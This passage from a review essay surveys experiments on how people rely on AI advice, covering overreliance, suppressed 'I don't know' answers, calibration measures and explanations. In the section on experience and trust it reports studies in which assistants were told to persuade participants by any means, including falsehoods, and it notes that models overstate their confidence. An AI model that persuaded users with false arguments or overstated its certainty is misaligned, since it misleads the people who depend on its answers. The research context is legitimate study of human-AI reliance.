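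Two further experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. One added time pressure, and the other added payment with feedback on each question. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but neither removed the pattern. A correct chatbot offset some of the harm from time pressure and increased the benefit of payment, while a wrong one lowered accuracy in every condition.

People can also decline to answer, which is often the best choice when they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. They chose these details because little text about them exists online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash,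 almost always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments added payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the results of the final two, in which the screen reminded these participants of the payment rule at every question.

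| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so they must have missed some that they would have answered correctly without it. A few of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since "green" counted as correct for the turtle. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose with AI from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without payment, and from 38 to 74 with payment.

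Payment made people consult the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and those with AI got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. Participants with access to AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

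The researchers argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing it was usually wrong. Under this payment rule, anyone who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong should give it, and most people's experience of chatbots would suggest that the AI's answer was probably right. So the experiments show what happens when people expect an AI to be reliable and it isn't. The researchers acknowledge that it is still untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

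Neither set of experiments measures how often AI misleads people in everyday use, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. If people behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot would improve their scores as long as it was right on more than about 36% of questions. If it was right on 95%, they would score about 69%, compared with 46% on their own. They would still accept most of the wrong answers, but would receive far fewer.

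### Whether experience corrects trust

People who use an AI repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier, people learned to tell an always-right assistant from an always-wrong one only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Trust also fell slowly in those experiments.

The first experiment used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and showed participants the correct answer after every conversation. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with participants, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth, it disagreed with them about a question on which they had been unsure, and it persuaded 61%, even though it had been wrong four times in a row. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 95%. When another group had the same conversations without seeing the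 correct answers, both assistants persuaded about 90%.

In the fifth conversation, the assistants gave correct arguments to about half of the participants and incorrect arguments to the rest. In the group that saw the correct answers, this conversation raised average confidence on its question from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Jones and colleagues found that trust in the assistant started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. They had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved itself. In their last experiment, which used GPT-5, the assistant won 83% of its first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the fifth conversation, it won 90% if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The human advisers' record made little difference, perhaps because they could not explain even correct answers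 convincingly.

People who never saw the correct answers still noticed some errors. Over the first four conversations, they sided with the always-right assistant in 83% of disagreements and with the always-wrong one in 53%. Participants also said afterwards that the always-right assistant had been wrong less often. Yet in the fifth conversation they relied on both equally. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

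People's own knowledge is a limited defence against false arguments. Across the experiments, these arguments were less persuasive when someone was confident and correct, but people had got 45% of the questions they felt at least 90% sure about wrong. The questions were deliberately hard and participants earned nothing for being right, so people may resist better when they know a subject or have something to lose. The researchers had also told the assistants to persuade people by any means, including false statements. An AI that is wrong by accident may argue less effectively.

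### Why people accept wrong advice

One explanation is that checking costs more than it seems to be worth. Suppose a person thinks that the advice is wrong with probability $q$, and that a check would reveal an error with probability $d$. If catching an error saves her an amount $S$, and a check costs her $k$ in time and effort, checking pays only if

$$q \times d \times S > k.$$

In the paid film questions, someone who spotted a wrong answer and said "I don't know" saved 10 cents. If she thought the AI was wrong one time in five and that she could catch half of its errors, checking was worth an average of 1 cent per question, or less if it sometimes led her to reject right answers.

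This account fits the finding that people relied on the AI less when they were paid for accuracy. It also fits differences between people. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less and did better on the questions where it was wrong. Jones and colleagues also found such people harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade. The account also predicts that people will check less as an AI becomes more reliable, because $q$ falls, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. If the effort of checking were the whole explanation, a large enough reward should remove the problem, but rewards of 10 cents are too small to test this.

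The cost account takes a person's estimate of $q$ as given, but in these experiments the estimate was badly wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a fluent answer reduces how much people think they need to know before they commit themselves. The large rise in confidence fits this idea, but it would also occur if people believed that AI is usually right.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment gives some evidence that the way an AI presents its answer affects whether people accept it. GPT-4.5 tried to talk people out of correct answers they were very sure of. It succeeded 42% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time when the screen displayed its answer without reasons. The conversations included both arguments and fluent prose, so the experiment can't show which of the two persuaded people. Assistants that flattered people in their first message were also more likely to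 win them over, but the researchers did not vary flattery experimentally, so it may not have been the cause.

A lack of feedback would explain why the mistaken estimate lasts. A person who follows an AI's advice on diet or investments may wait years for the result, and even then many other things could have caused it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom that soon goes away may never learn whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues compared groups with and without feedback, and the difference between them is the most direct evidence for any of these explanations. Even with feedback, though, 61% of people were still persuaded by the assistant they knew had been wrong four times in a row.

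These explanations are compatible. A person may overestimate the AI because its answers are fluent, never learn otherwise because nobody corrects her, and then reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

### Rejecting good advice

The pooled evidence suggests that people also reject a lot of good advice. When there are only two options, overriding the AI either corrects an error or introduces one, so a person who ends up less accurate than the AI alone must have introduced more errors than she corrected. In the hotel-review experiment, people scored 69% with an AI that was right 73% of the time, so for every 100 reviews they rejected four more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

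Researchers found the same tendency in advice between people long before chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review that found people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (a weight of advice of about 0.33), when moving halfway (0.5) would make them more accurate.

The clearest example with AI comes from Jones and colleagues' third experiment. Some participants saw only a one-sentence hint from "the LLM Assistant" stating the correct answer. When the hint contradicted an answer they were confident about, 32% accepted it the first time. By the fourth question only 28% did, even though the earlier hints had all been right and participants had seen the correct answer after each question. In the same experiment, among participants who received no feedback, an assistant that argued for the right answer in conversation persuaded 81% over the first four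 questions. So people who reject a correct one-line answer might still accept a wrong one that is argued well.

People can also miss good advice by not asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants got 29% of questions wrong even when the chatbot was set to give the right answer. They asked and then rejected the answer on only about 4% of questions, so most of these mistakes came when they didn't ask. Not consulting the chatbot was not unreasonable, because it was right only half the time overall, hardly more often than people working alone.

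Attempts to reduce overreliance can make underreliance worse. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preprint on how people look for health information, cites earlier work suggesting that lowering trust may lead people to avoid AI altogether, without making them better at judging its advice.

The paper-mill operators described earlier were professionals who also rejected good automation, but their controllers were not language models. The 2024 meta-analysis included doctors as well as students and online workers, and found no significant difference between types of participant, but it compared overall performance, not how often people rejected correct advice. Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues recruited participants online or through universities, so their experiments can't show how often doctors or engineers discount good advice from a language model.

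## Does showing how sure the AI is help people?

People often can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so an interface could show how likely each answer is to be right. For example, the doctor's software could show a percentage beside each label. This helps her only if the percentage is informative about that particular image and she knows how to use it.

### Calibration and discrimination

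Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it marks "90%", on 60% of those it marks "60%", and so on. The table compares three versions of the doctor's software. All three give the same labels to the same 100 images, and 80 of the labels are right, but the versions show different confidence percentages beside them.

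| | Printed confidence | Right labels | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% on every image | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Version B | 90% on 60 images, 65% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Version C | 99% on 60 images, 90% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

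$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is one group of answers, $N$ is the total number, and conf and acc are the group's average confidence and accuracy. For version C, this gives 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.15. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the score discriminates. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

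Version A is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages only show the software's average accuracy, so they don't help the doctor with any single image. Version B lets her adjust her reliance image by image. Under Liao's model, she should overrule the software on the 40 doubtful images if she is more than 65% sure of a different reading, and on the other 60 if she is more than 90% sure.

Version C separates right labels from wrong ones as well as version B does, but its percentages are too high. A hospital that keeps records of which labels were right could correct this by printing 90% instead of 99%, and 65% instead of 90%. It could not repair version A this way, because the records would show only that labels marked 80% are right 80% of the time.

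Even version B helps only if the doctor reads the doubtful images more accurately than the software does. If she gets 75% of those 40 images right, she can decide them herself and bring the total correct to 54 + 30 = 84. If she gets only 60% right, she would do better to follow the software on those too, and the percentages would not help her.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Software that labels X-rays usually computes a score for each possible label in normal operation. A chatbot writes text, so researchers need a way to attach a score to that text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods on medical consultations and groups them by whether they use token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's own statement of how sure it is.

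A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has options A to D, researchers can compare the probabilities of the four letters. For a written answer, they can show the model its own response, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "True". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses this method, called P(True), and also prompts the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

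To measure agreement, researchers ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This takes several times as much computing as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage over the confidence numbers that models state, because they don't depend on a model's ability to report its own uncertainty. Stated numbers have a poor record. When Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five language models how confident they were in their answers to reasoning problems, all five overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%.

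*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity reached an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, so the models seem to contain some information about their own errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. But the preprint also cites a 2023 study in which, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities.

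Direct comparisons have not clearly shown which confidence score works best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested three scores on 50 hard science questions with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with being right, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was best for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, the model got almost everything wrong and gave a usable confidence figure on only three of 50 problems. Those figures averaged 92%.

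Small technical choices in computing a confidence score can matter as much as the type of method. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, on multiple-choice science questions. The calibration error was 0.38 when the confidence score averaged the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and 0.58 when it summed them. Asking the model to judge its own answer gave an error of 0.32 or 0.34, depending on the wording of the prompt.

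*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training improved a score that combines agreement with stated confidence. The score's calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in the training data, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions. After training, the score was therefore about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as it had been on familiar ones before training.

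These studies used different models and questions, and sometimes used the same term to mean different things. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), an audit of earlier comparisons, describes one comparison in which "label probability" came from ten repeated samples because token probabilities were unavailable. Several of the models are small or old, so the exact figures may not hold for today's leading models. A company that wants to display confidence would have to test its confidence score on the questions its own users ask.

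### What people think the model knows

Chatbots don't usually display a confidence score, so people must judge an answer from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information people lose this way. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced, and computed a confidence score for each answer from token probabilities. Participants saw each answer and the model's explanation, but not the score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

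The models' scores had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates matched the models' real accuracy less closely than the scores did, mainly because people were too optimistic. The questions were spread evenly over the range of the score, which probably makes the score look more useful than it would be on everyday questions, although people judged answers to the same questions.

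People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at spotting the errors. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for other people, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses). A designer who asks a model for longer explanations may therefore increase people's trust without helping them judge which answers are right.

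The wording also had a strong effect. People's estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". The wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence, so the researchers examined what would happen if the two matched by keeping only the trials in which they happened to. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better than with ordinary explanations. But no participant used a chatbot whose hedges always matched its confidence, so the researchers could not observe whether people would learn to use such hedges.

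Participants in the multiple-choice groups also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's response. Honest hedges did not make their answers more accurate. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the doctor who reads only 60% of the doubtful images correctly, they could see that an answer was unreliable but had no better one. Hedges might have more effect when people can look the answer up, ask someone or decline to answer.

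Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities justify. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may produce whatever text best supports that answer. The experiment did not test either idea.

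A long answer may contain one false sentence among many true ones, and a single hedge doesn't show which one is false. An interface could highlight the doubtful passages instead. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* includes a method that could help identify them by splitting an answer into claims and computing the uncertainty of each from its tokens. But Steyvers and colleagues tested one hedge per answer, and they say it is an open question whether their results apply to longer responses. Highlighting might direct people to the sentence they need to check, or it might make them trust everything that is not highlighted.

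### Speed as a sign of confidence

People also infer confidence from how quickly an answer arrives. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on such inferences. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times from the same human data, so the robot and the person behaved alike.

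Participants took faster responses as a sign of greater confidence, and this effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot than for the person. They also rated the robot as more confident overall (54 compared with 46). The difference remained when the researchers removed the pictures and called the robot a "computer algorithm" (57 compared with 48). It was smaller in a general-knowledge quiz (63 compared with 59), and the ratings did not differ significantly when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

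These impressions seem to depend on what people already believe about a system's ability. In the last experiment, participants first watched two artificial agents, one more accurate than the other. When the two later performed equally well, people still rated the previously more accurate agent as more confident (59 versus 55). In another experiment, 52 people could change their own choice after receiving advice. When the advice disagreed with their choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm. That experiment did not manipulate perceived confidence, so participants may have followed the algorithm because they thought it was more accurate.

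People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so their speed is often a fair clue to their confidence. A chatbot's speed also depends on its servers and the length of its answer. Some models spend longer on hard problems, so a delay may be informative, but users may misinterpret it. None of the agents in these experiments was a chatbot, so we don't yet know how much speed affects reliance on one.

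Colombatto and Fleming suggest that an interface could counter this illusion by stating how accurate the system is overall, or by flagging quick answers that people would otherwise be too confident in.

### Overall accuracy, confidence scores and similar cases

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did little to improve their decisions in the one experiment that compared this directly with showing confidence scores for individual cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from census data whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. A machine-learning model gave correct advice on 32 of the 40, so anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

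One group worked without AI, and a second saw only the AI's prediction. A third also learned before starting that the AI was right 80% of the time. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, as a percentage. A fifth saw how often the AI had been right about similar people, with a reminder of its overall accuracy. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the AI's mistakes, and used it to sort the people the AI made predictions about into groups.

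The table gives the scores and the odds of accepting the AI's advice, relative to the odds for people who saw only the prediction. The odds are calculated from the published regressions. If someone would otherwise accept 80% of the advice, doubling the odds raises this to about 89%.

| Participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds: right advice | Odds: wrong advice, low score | Odds: wrong advice, high score |
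|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them somewhat more willing to accept its advice, but no better at choosing when to accept it. The figure may have helped little because everyone found out after each decision whether it was correct, so the other groups could estimate the AI's accuracy themselves.

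The two groups with case-by-case information did significantly better than people without AI. A fairer test of a display is to compare them with people who saw only the prediction. By that comparison, people shown confidence scores did 3.5 points better and people shown similar cases did 2.5 points better. With about 55 people per group, each figure could be off by more than 3 points, so the gain from confidence scores is borderline and the gain from similar cases could be chance.

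The improvement came mainly from people accepting more of the right advice. Both displays roughly doubled the odds of accepting it. They also made people more suspicious of wrong advice with a low score, but less suspicious of wrong advice with a high score. The researchers had deliberately given half of the AI's errors a high score, so the two effects largely cancelled out, and people accepted about as much wrong advice overall as those who saw only the prediction. If the score were better at separating right advice from wrong, fewer errors would get a misleadingly high score.

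*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) presents the same study as a lesson for medicine. It emphasises that showing people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, while showing its accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support a weaker claim. Plain confidence scores did at least as well as accuracy on similar cases. When the AI was wrong but confident, people shown its accuracy on similar cases accepted its advice less often than people shown confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The similar-cases group still accepted the advice more often than people shown neither. The participants were members of the public guessing incomes, so the results may not carry over to doctors.

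Accuracy on similar cases does have a practical advantage, because a hospital could calculate it from its own records for software that displays no confidence. The measure could also improve with better grouping of cases, since the tree that Behzad and colleagues used could tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time.

### When a display does harm

A person who treats "doubtful" as "wrong" can be worse off with an accurate confidence score than with none. Version B of the doctor's software marks 40 labels as doubtful, and 26 of them are right. If she rejected all 40, she would fix 14 errors but introduce 26, leaving 68 images correct. If she ignored the percentages and accepted every label, 80 would be correct. Parasuraman and Riley describe how false alarms led operators to disregard automation, and needless hedges resemble those false alarms.

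Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's suggested answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right by themselves.

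On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high when the AI's advice was right and low when it was wrong, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had a medium label. The researchers call the first set of labels "calibrated", but those labels also perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. No real confidence score does this, so the 20-point gain is closer to a best case than to what a typical confidence display would achieve.

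The researchers also measured how often each label led people to the harmful choice compared with the helpful one. In the table, a value above 1 means the harmful choice was more common.

| Label | Right at first, wrong advice: switching compared with keeping | Wrong at first, right advice: keeping compared with switching |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
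| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People who began with the right answer usually kept it even when the AI confidently gave wrong advice, though they gave it up more often than when the AI expressed low confidence. Low confidence in right advice did more harm than high confidence in wrong advice. When people began with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they usually accepted it if the AI expressed high confidence, but mostly kept their own answer if it expressed low confidence. The difference in harm may reflect how hard the puzzles were. People who are usually wrong on their own have few right answers to lose and a lot to gain from good advice, so unnecessary doubt harms them more. Confident errors could be more harmful for an expert who is usually right.

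Some of these differences may come from the puzzles rather than the labels, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same label. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the results. People also switched to wrong advice less often with a medium label than with a low one, which would be odd if the labels were the only cause.

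The experiment doesn't settle whether words work better than percentages, because it didn't test a version with numbers. The researchers chose words because people interpret numbers differently, and they cite one study in which 75% counted as high confidence and another in which it counted as medium. But "slightly confident" may be just as open to interpretation.

Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the confidence matched the correctness of the advice made much less difference (2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't). A company that adjusted its display to please users would therefore have a reason to make the AI sound more confident than it should.

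## Do explanations and sources help people catch errors?

A doctor can tell from a confidence score that a label is doubtful, but not what is wrong with it, which an explanation might show her. Suppose the software outlines the part of the X-ray that most influenced its label, and the outline surrounds a metal clip outside the lung. She then has a reason to reject this label, regardless of the software's average accuracy. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, describes the hope that explanations would make an AI's flaws obvious in this way. It also quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who thinks they often create an "illusion of understanding" instead.

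Researchers use the word "explanation" for two things. The outline on the X-ray describes how the model reached its output. A chatbot's explanation is an argument that its answer is right, and the model may have reached that answer another way. People easily confuse the two. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), nine of the 16 people who answered questions with ChatGPT took its explanations as a more or less accurate account of how it had reached its answers.

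### Explanations make people accept more advice

In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But the AI was much better at the task than they were, so the explanations could have raised scores just by persuading people to accept more of the advice. In one experiment, people correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as real or fake on their own and 74.6% with the AI's explained advice, while the AI alone classified 87.0% correctly.

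In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short argument based on a test-preparation book for the logic questions.

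On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding an explanation to the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the score alone and 88% with both. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, accuracy on the AI's errors rose by about 5 points with explanations, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious to people anyway.

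Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for the AI's second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. Highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either, so the quality of the AI's explanations was not the only problem.

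The AI in that experiment could only classify text, whereas today's language models write their own explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from GPT-4o. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. A quarter of the participants saw only the model's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

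Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect of borderline statistical significance, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Since GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, people who couldn't judge its predictions at all should have gained about 4 points of accuracy for every 10-point increase in how often they followed them. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more, much as in the used-car experiment. This may explain why accuracy didn't improve detectably, but the increase in reliance may also have been too small to produce a detectable gain.

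Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive, but their experiment did not confirm this. About 30% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one scored higher than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers expect the same pattern with newer models, which generated similar explanations, but they did not test those explanations on people.

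### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, a preprint by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports a clear benefit from explanations, but on only one of its two tasks. In the first of its three studies, 27 people each solved up to 16 visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written argument from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced, or a heatmap from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles.

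| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. When they then saw the explanation, their accuracy did not improve further, and their confidence rose by a statistically significant but small amount, only a fifth of a point. Everyone saw the explanation last, and no group reconsidered a third time without one, so some of the rise may have come from thinking about the puzzle again.

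Participants also rejected a lot of good advice, even when it came with explanations. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that figure held for these puzzles, participants would have scored far more than 49.8% by accepting every answer.

In the second study, Cohen and colleagues compared formats for AI advice by dividing 100 people into five groups of 20 and giving each person ten puzzles. One group had no AI, and the other four saw advice that was right on six of the ten puzzles. Of those four, one group saw only the AI's answer, and each of the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap, or a probability for each of the eight options. People without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

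The formats seemed to differ more in how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. People with written explanations did so in 13 of 80 decisions (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people with probabilities. But the test across all four formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). With 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference or found one by chance.

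Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the formats used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers that came with written explanations, and DCNet supplied those that came with probabilities. The researchers chose the puzzles for each group separately so that each model would be right on six, which meant the two groups judged different errors. DCNet's errors may have been easier to spot, or its puzzles easier to solve.

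Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of letting a rule decide when to use the AI. The rule took DCNet's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. In the group that saw probabilities, the rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Acceptance of right advice would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, but recovery from errors would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation was based on only 20 people's answers, and no participant used the system.

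The third study used LSAT questions, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was again right on six questions out of ten. It had 80 participants in four groups of 20.

| Participants saw | Right advice accepted | Errors corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
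| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanations were the only group to outperform the AI, by 12.5 points. They also scored 24 points higher than people who saw only the answer. About two-thirds of that advantage came from accepting more right advice, and the rest came from correcting more errors, which persuasion alone would not produce.

The evidence for better error correction is weaker than it looks. The preprint reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for the differences in error correction and in accuracy. Two different outcomes are unlikely to match so closely, so one figure is probably a copying mistake. A rough check that treats every decision as independent gives about 33 for accuracy but only about 7 for error correction, which is just short of significance. The large difference in accuracy is therefore fairly secure for these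 participants and questions, but the difference in error correction may not be.

ChatGPT's explanations may also have succeeded because they covered every answer option, regardless of who wrote them. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about each option and its confidence in each, so participants probably saw a comment on the correct option even when ChatGPT had chosen another. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' idea of presenting the case for a second answer, and it might help people more than an argument for one answer would. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they hadn't helped people more than a confidence score did either.

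An earlier version of the preprint described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations increase confidence and reliance without improving performance, and sometimes make it worse. The later version drops the term and concludes more cautiously that the best form of support depends on the task. This fits the results better, since ChatGPT's explanations improved accuracy on the LSAT questions, but Claude's did not improve it on the visual puzzles. However, the models and explanations also differed between the two tasks, so we can't be sure that the task itself caused the difference.

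### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a general reason why explanations often fail to improve decisions. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In their main example, an AI reports whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze herself or trust the AI's answer. If the AI draws its route, she can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

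The check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out. If the AI's line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another. The check's usefulness also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a route to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit.

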